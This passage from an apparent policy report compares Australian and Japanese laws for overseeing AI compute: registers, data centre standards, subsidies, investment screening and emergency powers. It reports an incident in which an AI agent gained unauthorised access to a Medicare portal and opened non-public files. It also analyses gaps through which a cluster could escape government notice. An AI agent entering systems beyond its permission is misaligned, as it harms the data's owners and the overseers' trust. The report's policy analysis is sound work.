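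A third set of powers deals with serious incidents, and it reaches further than the rest of the Act. An incident must be affecting a critical infrastructure asset, or be likely to. There must be a material risk of serious harm to national security, defence or the country's stability, or a link to a declared national emergency. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise three kinds of action for up to 20 days at a time, with the option of renewal:

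| Action | Main extra conditions |
|---|---|
| Order a company to provide information | The order is proportionate and technically feasible |
| Order a company to do or stop doing something | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the order is necessary, proportionate and feasible |
| Have ASD intervene in the computers itself | It is a cyber security incident, an order to the company would not be enough, and the Prime Minister and Defence Minister agree |

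In an intervention, ASD can alter or delete programs, disconnect machines from a network and remove them from the building. Police can help by using reasonable force against property, but not against people. Neither an order nor an intervention can involve a counterattack on whoever caused the incident.

These powers can also apply to assets that are not critical themselves, as long as they relate to one of the 11 sectors. Suppose an AI agent in a rented Sydney cluster is attacking a large electricity network. The network is the critical asset, but the government could direct the data centre's operator to cut off the agent's machines, even if the data centre is not on the register. If the operator refused, ASD could disconnect the machines itself.

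This makes the Act quite strong once an AI system is visibly damaging essential services, but much weaker before then. The powers cover an "imminent" incident, so the government might act if it learned that an agent was about to launch an attack. But a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months is hard to describe as an imminent incident affecting a particular power station or hospital.

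Each time the government uses these powers, the Secretary must report the incident to Parliament's intelligence committee. The department's annual report must include the number of authorisations of each kind and cover any security directions the minister has issued. The government therefore can't use the powers in complete secrecy, even though the asset's name may never become public.

### Penalties and the 2026 review

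The Act's fines are small. A company can be fined at most A$82,500 for failing to register or to report an incident, and A$412,500 for disobeying a security direction. These maximums are 50 and 250 penalty units at A$330 each, the value set in November 2024, multiplied by five, as is usual for companies. The UK Bill would allow far larger fines for disobeying a direction. But Australia has stronger sanctions in some cases. Disobeying an order during a serious incident is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and courts can issue injunctions to enforce the other duties.

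Jill Slay reviewed the Act for the government between November 2025 and January 2026 (Slay 2026, *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*). According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to streamline and modernise*, the review found that the Act had laid a strong foundation and significantly strengthened national security. But iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"* reports that the review found companies treating the penalties as a "cost of doing business".

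Thomas gives some support to the complaint about weak compliance, reporting that only just over half of responsible entities submitted their annual risk reports for 2023–24 and 78% of those reports came from the energy sector. That was the first year the reports were mandatory, and Thomas was writing for a firm that sells help with compliance, so the submission rate may be a poor guide to later years.

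Companies have mostly objected to the Act's complexity. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Independent review of the SOCI Act* reports that the review found the Act had made boards more aware of security and incidents more visible, but called for major changes to reduce duplication with other laws. In its submission, the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD, 2025) saw no strong case for extending the Act to more companies or adding duties, given how often Parliament had already expanded it.

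In *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, Nicholls argued the opposite, calling the Act's lack of explicit coverage of AI services a critical gap. He is right that the Act does not mention them, but a company that sells access to an AI model is probably already providing a "data processing service", which the Act defines very broadly. Adding "AI services" to that definition would change little unless Parliament also changed the customer test, which excludes most AI compute.

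The government opened a consultation on reform when it published the review on 25 March 2026. The Department of Home Affairs' announcement, *Consultation opens on critical infrastructure reforms* (2026), described the changes as urgent and the Act as protection against espionage, sabotage and coercion through foreign involvement. The law firm Maddocks says that comments on a consultation paper closed on 31 July and that the proposals would extend the meaning of cyber security incidents to AI and automated systems. This extension should remove the doubt about agents that act without instructions.

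White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act* reports that the government is also considering a register with different information requirements for different classes of asset. This proposal may matter more for compute oversight, because Home Affairs could then ask data centres for their electrical capacity and how many AI chips they hold, without asking ports and water companies the same questions.

### Two data centres compared

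Under the Act, the answers to the five questions about compute differ greatly depending on who the customers are. The table compares a data centre that mainly handles business critical data for federal agencies with a cluster that only trains AI for a foreign company and that the minister has not listed or declared.

| Question | Cluster training AI for a foreign company | Data centre mainly serving federal agencies |
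|---|---|---|
| Which facilities exist, and where? | No duty to register | Location on the register |
| Who owns and controls them? | No duty to report | Holders of 10% or more, and the investors behind them |
| What chips do they hold? | Officials can ask only during a serious incident | Not on the register, but officials can ask if it is relevant |
| Who uses them, and for what? | Officials can ask only during a serious incident | Not on the register, but officials can ask if it is relevant |
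| Can the government order something to stop? | Only during a serious incident | Yes, to deal with a security risk or a serious incident |

Ministers could change much of the left-hand column without a new Act. They can list classes of asset in the rules, which could in principle include commercial data centres above a set number of megawatts. They can also require more information for the register, which could include details of chips. Before listing a class, the minister would have to consult the states and be satisfied that the assets are critical to national security, defence or the country's stability. That is easier to argue for a data centre that many businesses depend on than for one whose only customer is training a model for use overseas. Private clusters would still be hard to include because they may not relate to any of the Act's sectors. The government is considering separate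 standards for large AI data centres. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a paper from the Prime Minister's department, sought views on them.

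## Australia's proposed mandatory standards for large AI data centres

The proposed standards would reach much of the AI compute that the SOCI Act does not cover, because they depend on a data centre's size and on who trains AI in Australia, regardless of what data the machines hold. As of early December 2026, none of the standards was law and the government had not published a bill. It wants to legislate in early 2027.

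### From guidance to a promised law

*Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) recounts that the National AI Plan of December 2025 favoured voluntary guidance over new laws. The government also abandoned a proposal for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk uses of AI. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, that proposal came out of two and a half years of consultation, which found existing laws inadequate. Ministers gave almost no explanation for dropping it.

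In March 2026 the Australian government published expectations for companies that build data centres and AI infrastructure. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said in the government's press release that they set out what Australia "requires" from data centre companies, but they were not binding. They applied to hyperscale, colocation and AI-focused sites but not to smaller ones, according to w.media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres*.

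Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding rules for large data centres in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) explains that these centres would have to meet requirements on power, grid connection and water, and that a new Office of AI would coordinate the government's work on AI policy and regulation. The Office sits in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. White & Case's client briefing *Australian AI Update* says the speech reversed the government's previous direction. It also notes that the package included fast-tracked approvals, which give developers a reason to accept the rules.

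Albanese then needed the support of the states and territories, which control most planning decisions. On 26 August National Cabinet, where he meets their leaders, agreed to develop consistent mandatory standards on energy, water, land use and skills, according to w.media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026). The law firm Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* reported that the planned legislation would also include conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but said it was unclear what these were. PM&C's consultation paper, published about three weeks later, partly explained them.

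### The 30 MW and 100 MW thresholds

The paper sets out five requirements for large data centres. They should contribute to the energy transition, use little water, impose no net costs on consumers and communities, consult local people and councils, and help to train workers. Mills reports that the duties would depend on size:

| Size of data centre | Reported duties |
|---|---|
| Under 30 MW | None |
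| 30–100 MW | Baseline requirements on energy and water |
| Over 100 MW, or a company portfolio of 150 MW | Heavier obligations, including community engagement and workforce development |

International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) gives the same lower limit of 30 MW.

These thresholds are much higher than the UK Bill's 1 MW because they serve a different purpose. A 2 MW hall can be vital to a hospital, but it makes little difference to the electricity grid or a city's water supply. For compute oversight, 30 MW is a high threshold, because a site just below it could hold roughly 7,000 to 12,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, depending on how the operator uses the power.

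The portfolio test would cover a company with two 80 MW sites, neither of which exceeds 100 MW. Mills does not say whether sites under 30 MW count towards the total. If they do not, a company could spread a lot of compute across 29 MW sites without meeting either threshold. The reach of the limits also depends on whether they refer to rated IT load or total facility power. With typical overheads, a site that draws 100 MW in total has only about 67–83 MW for its computers.

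### Power, water and the grid

Albanese said in his speech that the next generation of large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, a policy that lawyers and journalists call the "net-generator" rule. Baracz (2026), in *Concerns rise over AI data centre adoption in Australia*, quotes him as promising a legal duty to "underwrite new power supply". An operator could probably do this by signing a long contract that lets an energy company finance a new wind or solar farm, and would not need to build a power station next door.

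A data centre with an average demand of 70 MW uses about 0.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need about 280 MW of capacity to generate as much. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia moves to legislate net-generator requirement for large-scale data centres* cites a forecast that demand from Australian data centres will grow from 3 TWh to 30 TWh by 2035.

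Operators would also have to support the new generation with "firming", meaning sources that can supply power on demand, because generation that matches a data centre's consumption over a year can still fall short on a windless night. International Business Times lists batteries, pumped hydro and natural gas as options. Operators would pay for their grid connections and any extra water infrastructure they need, and would have to cut consumption when the regional grid is under stress. The article does not divide these duties between the two size tiers.

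Energy ministers are working on an overlapping set of rules. In May they agreed that data centres should offset their demand with renewable generation and report openly on their energy use, according to *Data centres bring clean firm energy be flexible and pay their way*, a release from the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the electricity market rules. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) reports that in July they agreed to make the offset mandatory, although Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented. A large AI data centre could therefore face energy duties under both the proposed standards and the electricity rules, and the electricity rules could come first.

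### Conditions for training AI

The consultation paper treats AI training separately from the data centre buildings. It argues that training AI in Australia would benefit the country's security and safety, and it proposes conditions for the companies that do it. Some of these conditions are economic or cultural, such as investing in local skills and research, and supporting the writers, musicians and journalists whose livelihoods AI affects.

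The safety conditions are more important for compute oversight. According to Mills, operations in Australia that train frontier AI models (the most advanced at a given time) could face minimum security and safety expectations, and would have to disclose "reportable AI incidents" to the authorities. International Business Times describes the same proposal more firmly, as binding baselines for companies "authorized" to carry out large-scale training. "Authorized" could mean that companies would need a permit, but Mills does not mention one.

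The data centre's operator would be responsible for power, water and the grid, while the company training the model would be responsible for safety and incident reports. If an AI developer rented a 200 MW hall from a colocation company, each would have its own duties, but a developer that owned its building would have both sets. This division would avoid a problem with the UK Bill, under which a developer that fills a rented hall with its own chips may have no duties.

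As ministers have presented them, the standards would not add data centres to the SOCI register. PM&C describes data centres as "critical infrastructure for the modern economy", but this does not make a site a critical asset under the SOCI Act. None of the paper's five requirements for large data centres is about registration or ownership, so a 200 MW training site could meet every AI standard and still be missing from the register. The Department of Home Affairs is revising the SOCI Act through a separate consultation, set out in its *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026).

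### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. According to a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, *澳大利亚将对人工智能开发企业提出强制性安全要求* (王, 2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Albanese revealed the breach that month while attending the UN General Assembly in New York, and OpenAI apologised.

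The proposal on incident reporting did not obviously originate with the breach. The consultation paper was out by 18 September, when a reporter who covered it for the ABC, the national broadcaster, wrote about it in the newsletter *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026). The newsletter called the section on frontier safety a pleasant surprise, since experts had been urging such measures without much sign that the government was listening. Officials may have known about the breach when they finished the paper, but the public debate about it probably started afterwards, since the newsletter did not mention Medicare and world leaders usually gather at the UN in the following week.

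The Medicare breach showed why a duty on the developer was worth having. Under the SOCI Act, the organisation responsible for a critical asset must report a cyber incident once it becomes aware of one, so the duty does not cover incidents it fails to notice. The government heard about the breach from OpenAI about three months late, which suggests that the people running the portal had either missed it or not understood what they saw. An agent's developer may have logs of everything the agent did, and is sometimes the only party able to explain the incident.

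It also exposed a weakness in the September proposal, which was about companies training models in Australia. OpenAI's largest known site is in Texas. If OpenAI trained and ran the agent abroad, a rule about training in Australia would not have required it to report anything, however many Australian systems the agent entered.

### Six duties for frontier developers

The government commissioned a rapid review of the breach in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. Albanese accepted all of them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). But the review recommended only that the government *consider* making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and consider deadlines for doing so. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no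 duty and set no start date.

Albanese went further on the same day. He promised that the AI standards legislation would place six safety and security duties on frontier AI companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, presents this as the government's response to the breach. The companies would have to:

- assess the risks of their systems and add cyber security safeguards
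- maintain security controls while developing and deploying their models
- let third parties evaluate the models
- report incidents to the government
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks

According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia. Where those companies train their models would therefore matter much less, and the duties would plainly cover OpenAI. This fixes the main weakness of the September proposal, but it also moves the policy away from data centres, because a colocation company would not become a frontier AI company by renting out space.

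The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The definition is sensible but vague, so a company could argue that its model is a little behind the leaders. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, though it would soon need updating.

One day later, news emerged that ministers might also make it a crime for an AI company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its models from causing harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has legislated liability on those terms. A company could then be prosecuted if its agent broke the law without being told to. The effect would depend on what courts accepted as reasonable steps.

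These measures are still proposals, though some coverage has described them as settled. The headline of Mills (2026), *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, calls the duties mandatory, but the article expects legislation in early 2027 and reports that the government has not yet specified the penalties. EconoTimes reported in November that ministers had set no date for introducing the legislation.

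### The objections

Data Centres Australia, the industry's main association, welcomed the general direction of the March expectations but had concerns about their scope and clarity. Its chief executive, Belinda Dennett, said members already met many of them voluntarily. She could point to A$3.1 billion of investment in energy infrastructure since 2020 and a further A$7.2 billion committed by 2030. She was more critical of a separate plan to limit the industry's use of power and water. National Account's *Can we protect our water and electricity from the data centre boom* quotes her warning that principles written without the industry "risk being impractical".

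The government responds that a single national framework will give investors certainty and speed up approvals. Albanese has also said that he does not want to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might then lose the investment altogether. The industry's own argument partly supports him, since binding rules should add little expense for companies that already meet them. But investors must choose sites and sign power contracts before they know what the law will require.

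HVAC&R News' *Federal government releases data centre expectations* reports that in March the Australian Conservation Foundation said companies should be compelled to build the renewable energy and water recycling they need. The foundation also complained that the expectations did not address where data centres should go. The July plan partly met these demands. It made new power supply a legal duty and, as Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reports, included requirements on site selection.

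Greenpeace then objected to the timetable and called for a moratorium on building and approving data centres until the law is in place, according to Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026). The objection is reasonable, because developers have an incentive to win approval before the rules tighten, and Albanese's promise covered only the "next generation" of sites. PM&C replies in its paper that Australia cannot do without the investment, which it considers essential to national security and productivity. That argument counts against a long moratorium, but it does not explain why sites approved in the meantime should be exempt from the new duties.

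Experts who wanted safety rules for frontier models had little to respond to before September, because the government had barely raised the subject, as cmwlsn noted. The safety priorities that ministers published in July mostly covered consumer and worker issues, such as privacy and surveillance pricing in shops. ADM+S said that overcoming a record of delay and fragmentation would take more than a joint press release.

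In its November announcement, the government promised duties for frontier developers and a dedicated regulator. In September, according to Mills, its position was still that existing agencies would handle AI safety. The regulator will need staff who can judge an evaluation of a frontier model. Australia's AI Safety Institute is an obvious place to find them, but it has A$29.9 million in funding and only an advisory role.

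### What Canberra would learn about a large cluster

If Parliament passed the standards roughly as ministers have described them, the government would probably learn where the largest data centres are. Officials would need each site's location and capacity to enforce a rule for sites above 30 MW, so they would end up with a list even if the law did not call it a register. The energy ministers' reporting plan would add figures on energy consumption. A site running close to full capacity day and night might be training a large model, but it could equally be serving millions of users.

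The government would learn less about owners, because the portfolio test would require it to work out which sites belong to the same company but not to trace the investors behind that company. The SOCI register records those investors well for the sites it includes. Officials could close the gap fairly easily by requiring the same ownership information from every data centre above 30 MW.

None of the announced duties would require an operator or developer to declare its chips. Officials could use a site's megawatts to estimate a rough maximum for the number of chips there, and a third party evaluating a model might ask what hardware the developer used to train it, but neither would produce an inventory.

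The standards would do most to show who is training advanced AI, and how. Frontier AI companies would have to disclose their safety frameworks, submit models for evaluation and report incidents, none of which the SOCI Act requires of an ordinary AI cluster. But the regulator would depend on companies to identify themselves. A developer that did not do so could rent a large data hall, and nothing announced so far would require the colocation company to report the developer's name or ask how it was using the hall. A know-your-customer rule for sites above 30 MW would help the regulator check whether developers had identified themselves.

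The proposed regulator could impose significant penalties, but ministers have not announced a power to halt a training run. The closest measure is an energy rule that would require data centres to cut their consumption when the grid is under stress. To comply, a data centre would need equipment and staff that can do this quickly, and a reliable way to receive the instruction. A government would need much the same arrangements to stop an AI cluster in an emergency.

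The energy rule would not give officials the legal authority to use them for that purpose, and it might not stop the right machines. An operator could meet a request to reduce load by switching to batteries, or by slightly slowing every chip while the training run continued. To respond to an AI system that was attacking essential services, the government would still have to rely on the SOCI Act's emergency powers.

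## Japan's economic security rules for cloud services and infrastructure

Japan has no register of data centres, but its industry ministry holds records that neither the UK nor Australia would routinely collect. These records list the type and number of AI chips and the dates they were due to begin operating. Companies provided this information to get subsidies.

The subsidies come from the Economic Security Promotion Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2022. Two of the Act's systems matter for AI compute. One requires infrastructure operators to submit important equipment for government review before they use it. The other lets the state subsidise companies to secure the supply of critical products, including cloud software. The Act also funds research and keeps sensitive patents secret. Foreign investment screening comes from an older law.

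### How the infrastructure review works

The review is meant to stop anyone outside Japan from using equipment inside the country's infrastructure to disrupt it. For example, a power company might unknowingly buy a control system that the supplier's home government could switch off. The system started on 17 May 2024 and covers 15 sectors, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *System for Ensuring Stable Provision of Specified Essential Infrastructure Services* (2025):

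- electricity, gas, oil and water
- railways, trucking, international shipping, ports, air transport and airports
- telecoms, broadcasting and post
- financial services and credit cards

The review covers only some companies in these sectors. The minister responsible for each sector sets criteria, publicly names the operators that meet them, and lists the relevant types of equipment. There were 258 named operators on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Miyake & Partners' newsletter *デジタル・ガバナンス サイバーセキュリティニュース No10 サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026).

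A review has four steps:

1. The operator agrees a contract to buy listed equipment, or to have another company maintain or manage it.
2. Before the equipment goes into service or the contractor starts work, the operator submits a plan to the minister.
3. The minister has 30 days to examine the plan, can shorten or extend that period, and may consult other parts of government.
4. If the minister finds a high risk of misuse, the minister can recommend changes and then order them.

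An order can go as far as making the operator cancel its plans, as Mondaq's *Japan enacts economic security law* explains.

The plan must include the equipment's product name and model, and at least the prefecture where it will be installed. It must name the supplier, its directors (with their nationalities) and anyone who directly holds 5% or more of its votes. It must also show whether a foreign government accounted for 25% or more of the supplier's sales in any of the last three years. The operator must provide the same information about suppliers of important components, contractors and subcontractors. Suppliers can send some of the more sensitive details directly to the minister rather than through their customer.

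This is good ownership information, but it covers only direct shareholders. An investor who controls the supplier through a chain of holding companies would be easier to trace on Australia's register.

### Cloud companies as suppliers

Neither data centres nor cloud services are on the list of sectors, so ministers cannot designate a company simply for running them. Ministers could designate a company with a cloud business for another activity, such as running a telecoms network. Otherwise, the review covers data centre and cloud companies only when they supply a designated operator.

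If a bank on the list moved its payment system to a cloud provider, and the system was one of the listed types, the bank would probably have to name the provider in its plan and describe the provider's owners, directors and security measures. The minister could then tell the bank to choose a different provider. But the plan would cover only the equipment behind the payment system. If the same provider had 20,000 AI chips in the next hall, the bank would have no reason to mention them and might not know about them.

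Japan's rules resemble Australia's customer test, except that the customer files the plan and the provider never has to describe its business as a whole.

Equipment that an operator makes itself or buys from a subsidiary is also exempt. This exemption has caused confusion when the operator writes the software but runs it on someone else's servers. In January 2026, the government's expert council on economic security law said in its *Recommendations for Further Promotion of Economic Security* (2026) that the operator should have to file in such cases.

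A cyber security law that the Diet passed in May 2025 requires the same listed operators to notify the government about certain important computers and report incidents affecting them. Miyake & Partners stresses that the duty covers computers the operator uses, regardless of who owns them, so moving a system to the cloud does not remove it. The cloud provider itself does not have to report to the government, but the firm's seminar slides advise contractors to expect customers to demand logs, quick warnings and help with investigations.

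### What the 2026 amendment left out

For a few months, it seemed Japan might regulate data centres directly. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a revision of the Act in November 2025, partly to strengthen data security because so much data had moved to the cloud (MLex's *Japan considers amending Economic Security Promotion Act as geopolitical risks rise* (2025)).

The expert council took up the idea two months later. It noted that European and Australian law already made data centre and cloud companies register, manage risks and report incidents. It said Japan needed to consider how to protect the large amounts of data held in data centres, and how to find out from providers where the country's data centres are, which would amount to a basic register. But the council worried about discouraging investment while companies were planning many new data centres, and concluded that the matter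 needed further careful study.

The amendment became law on 10 June 2026 without any of this. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's July 2026 summary, the amendment adds medical care to the infrastructure sectors, improves the filing process, extends support to services that critical products depend on, and sets up a think tank and a public-private council. None of the measures in the summary concerns data centres or data security.

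Two of the changes are still relevant to compute. Adding medical care will bring some hospitals' electronic record systems into the review, along with any cloud companies that host them. The addition must take effect by December 2027. The council suggested starting with at least one hospital in each region and reaching every prefecture by the third year.

The other change lets the state-backed Japan Bank for International Cooperation take on more risk in overseas projects that matter to economic security. Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote Economic Security-Linked Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) reported in February that data centres for AI could qualify. Japan still has no law requiring that the government be told about AI data centres within the country.

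### Why Japan subsidises AI chips as "cloud programs"

In December 2022 ministers added cloud programs to the list of critical products, alongside semiconductors, fertiliser and batteries. A cloud program is the software that lets customers use someone else's computers over a network. The industry ministry explained the decision in its policy for cloud programs, revised in February 2024. Companies with their main operations in Japan had only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and their share was falling. If they left the market, Japan would depend on foreign providers even for its most sensitive data, and those providers could cut off the service or let others see the data.

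The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) justifies state purchases of AI chips by reasoning that developers need powerful computers to write the next generation of cloud programs, so the computers are part of the production base. In its notes for applicants, METI treats AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, as a kind of cloud program. This stretches the category, but it let METI use an existing fund for AI without waiting for a new law.

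Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, received an early award of up to 6.8 billion yen in June 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023). A February 2024 application round was only for AI computers. That April, METI approved five plans, with combined awards of up to 72.5 billion yen (about US$470 million).

| Recipient | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
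| KDDI | 10.24 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | about 7.7 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 |

SoftBank followed in May 2024, with a subsidy of up to 42.1 billion yen. The state pays up to half of eligible costs for small and medium-sized companies and up to a third for large ones, and the companies pay the rest.

### What recipients have to promise

METI's rules are unusual among those covered so far in setting a minimum size in computing power. METI measures this in EFLOPS (a billion billion calculations per second), using the theoretical peak at half precision, a number format common in AI. Applicants had to plan for at least 0.75 EFLOPS by the first half of the 2025 financial year, or 7.5 EFLOPS by the end of the 2027 financial year.

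An NVIDIA H100 delivers just under a thousandth of an EFLOPS. The lower threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would need roughly 1 MW, and the higher one to about 7,600. The power needed to reach the lower threshold happens to be close to the UK Bill's threshold for data centres, but it would not be with newer chips.

The other main conditions are about who benefits:

- The service must have at least 100 users during the project.
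- The company must manage the service mainly from Japan.
- Prices must be below the market rate, to help start-ups build models.
- The project must run for at least three years after the computers are installed.
- The company must have a business continuity plan, and must try to expand supply if cloud programs become scarce.

Economy Middle East's *Japan to commit to build supercomputers for domestic AI development* describes the three-year condition as a duty to give generative AI developers access to the machines. METI also favoured applicants that would serve outside customers, and asked how firm their plans were, including which customers they would supply, when, and with how much computing power.

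On the application form, companies list the type and number of chips, counting individual chips rather than servers, and the date each batch will be available. Companies could include chips that manufacturers had not yet announced, so some of the answers were forecasts. METI told applicants to assume that a chip announced in 2025 would have twice the performance of a current one, and a chip announced in 2027 three times.

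Recipients report on their progress every year, and METI and the Cabinet Office analyse the reports together. NEDO, a government agency, pays out the money and checks how companies spend it. If METI revokes its approval of a plan, NEDO can demand repayment.

The conditions do much less to control where the technology goes. The expert council notes that the government has made measures against technology leaks a condition of support for five other products, including semiconductors and batteries, but not for cloud programs. Like every company, recipients must obey export control law, but METI's approval criteria do not require them to check what customers do with the chips or to turn away customers of a particular nationality.

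### Subsidies and legal duties as sources of information

Outsiders can also estimate planned compute from the subsidies. METI capped eligible costs at 7.7 billion yen per EFLOPS and subsidises at most half of them. Sakura's 50.1 billion yen subsidy therefore implies eligible costs of about 100 billion yen or more, and a plan for at least 13 EFLOPS, or roughly 13,000 H100s.

Governments find it easier to ask companies detailed questions when they are offering them funding. Companies have little reason to object because applying is voluntary, and officials can change the questions in the next funding round without going back to parliament. METI also has a reason to count chips that Ofcom would not have, because it needs to know what it is paying for.

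The government learns from subsidies only about companies that want them. METI designed the scheme for companies based in Japan, while foreign providers supply about 70% of the basic cloud market. A developer that wants to keep a cluster for itself would not meet the condition about users, and one that wants to hide a cluster would never apply. The reporting requirement is also temporary. For a cluster installed in 2025, the minimum period ends in 2028, when the chips will be old but still useful.

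A legal duty can cover every company above a threshold for as long as the company stays above it. The best method would probably put a short list of questions to all of these companies and more detailed questions to those that take public money.

The Act already gives METI a modest power to look beyond the recipients by surveying companies about the supply of a critical product. METI's policy is to use this power for cloud programs where necessary, and it could ask foreign cloud companies how much AI computing power they have in Japan. It has promised to keep such surveys narrow, use existing statistics where it can and rely mainly on cooperation.

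The 2026 amendment adds a power to ask a wide range of companies and investors for information when the supply of a critical product is at risk. It takes effect by 17 December 2026. The power would be useful if a subsidised provider were about to close or move abroad, but it gives METI no reason to ask about a cluster that is running normally.

### Foreign investment screening

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act governs foreign investment, with thresholds far lower than the UK's 25%. At the end of 2025, a foreign investor generally had to notify the government before buying 1% or more of a publicly traded company in a sensitive sector, or any shares in a private one. Sensitive sectors have included data processing and software since 2019. The rules therefore quite clearly cover a cloud company, but it is less clear whether they cover a company that only rents out space and power.

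Officials normally have 30 days to review an investment, but they can extend the review to five months. Ministers can then recommend that the investor change or abandon the investment, and can order this if the investor refuses.

A 1% threshold would produce very many filings without exemptions, so many investors can skip the notification if they promise not to take a board seat, propose selling the sensitive business or seek access to its secret technology. Stricter conditions apply to a "core" group of sectors, and investors owned by foreign governments generally cannot use the exemptions. In 2025 the government also withdrew the exemptions from investors whom a foreign state could compel to help it gather information.

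CISTEC (2025), a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, reported in December that an advisory council was reviewing the system. It also mentioned press reports of a plan to amend the law and create a committee modelled on CFIUS, the US body that reviews foreign investments.

The low threshold gives the government only limited help in overseeing compute. It helps officials notice a foreign investor seeking influence over a company such as Sakura. But as in the UK, a company already established in the country can build a cluster with its own money without a filing, and officials can ask about chips and customers only during a review.

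### Complaints about cost and secrecy

Designated operators say the infrastructure filings are too much work. They submitted 972 between May 2024 and March 2025, or almost four per operator. Each filing can involve passport copies and shareholder lists from several layers of suppliers, many of which have no direct dealings with the operator.

In response to the complaint, the expert council proposed letting companies use shareholder information up to six months old instead of two, leave out some supporting documents and file electronically. It also wanted operators to consult officials earlier. Under the current rules, equipment counts as introduced only when it is ready for use, so an operator may already have bought and installed a large system when it files. An objection at that point could be very expensive.

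Some members of a panel that discussed the extension to hospitals were less sympathetic. The record of its third meeting includes the argument that operators need better cyber security whether or not the law requires it. Another comment was that the system is not a strict licensing regime, so the government should do more to explain it to the companies affected. It is true that operators need no permit, but in practice a company that must wait 30 days and may be ordered to cancel will not notice much difference.

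The secrecy is harder to defend. The expert council published the number of filings but not how many led to a recommendation or an order. The government has also told the Diet that what it learns from accumulated reviews could be classified, according to Mondaq's *Establishment of a security clearance system in the economic security sector*. There is good reason to protect details of weak equipment, but the totals would reveal no weaknesses, and without them nobody outside government can judge whether the 972 filings made infrastructure safer. The expert council says the reviews prompted operators to check or improve measures such as access controls and protection against malicious software. The new public-private council may give companies more government information, under a duty of confidentiality, but this will not help the public.

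Global Trade Alert, which tracks government interventions in trade, classes the 2023 subsidy to Sakura as "certainly harmful", its label for measures that discriminate against foreign businesses. METI argues that losing the last domestic providers would be worse than distorting the market. But subsidies of this size seem unlikely to prevent that loss. The April 2024 awards were worth less than 0.3% of what customers worldwide spent on basic cloud services in 2021, and METI itself says that the business favours the largest companies. The awards look more sensible as a way to keep a few domestic options for sensitive data than as a way to win back the market.

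### What Tokyo would know about a large cluster

The answers to the five questions depend on how a cluster came to the government's attention.

| Question | Infrastructure review | AI computing subsidies | Investment screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facilities exist, and where? | Only equipment under review, by prefecture | Only subsidised clusters | Only businesses that foreign investors buy into or set up |
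| Who owns and controls them? | Suppliers' directors and direct holders of 5% or more | The company that applied | The foreign investor |
| What chips do they hold? | Models of the equipment under review | Types and numbers | Nothing routine |
| Who uses them, and for what? | The infrastructure operator | Planned customers, but not their work | Nothing routine |
| Can the government order something to stop? | It can block the equipment or the contractor | It can withdraw the money | It can block the investment |

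Even for subsidised clusters, the government would struggle to find out what customers are doing. In May 2026 Sakura told a government working group that it does not look at customers' data even where it technically could, and that it cannot if customers encrypt it (Sakura's presentation). This is normal for a cloud company, and most customers would insist on it. So METI could ask who rents the chips, but could not rely on Sakura to know whether a customer was training a model or running one.

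None of the powers in the table would stop a training run quickly. Withdrawing a subsidy might bankrupt a small provider, but the chips would keep running until then. The strongest power over critical products is meant to keep production going. It lets the state buy facilities and hire a company to operate them when private supply fails.

Japan's 2025 cyber legislation would be more useful during an attack. It provides for the police and the Self-Defence Forces to access a server being used for an attack and stop it being used that way. Miyake & Partners emphasises that this power belongs to the state and does not let companies hack back. If an AI agent were attacking a Japanese power company, the authorities could in principle disable the machines running it without waiting for the cloud provider to act. Like the equivalent powers in the UK and Australia, this power would be of little use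 against a developer quietly training a dangerous model.

The largest gap concerns a foreign cloud company that expands in Japan with its own money and rents the new chips to a private AI developer. It serves no infrastructure operator, seeks no subsidy and brings in no new investor, so the government may have no record of the cluster under any of the three systems. The expert council's proposal to ask providers where their data centres are would at least give the government the site's location. A question about the chips inside could be short, as METI's application form requires little more than their type, number and start date.

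## Singapore and Norway: compulsory licences and registration

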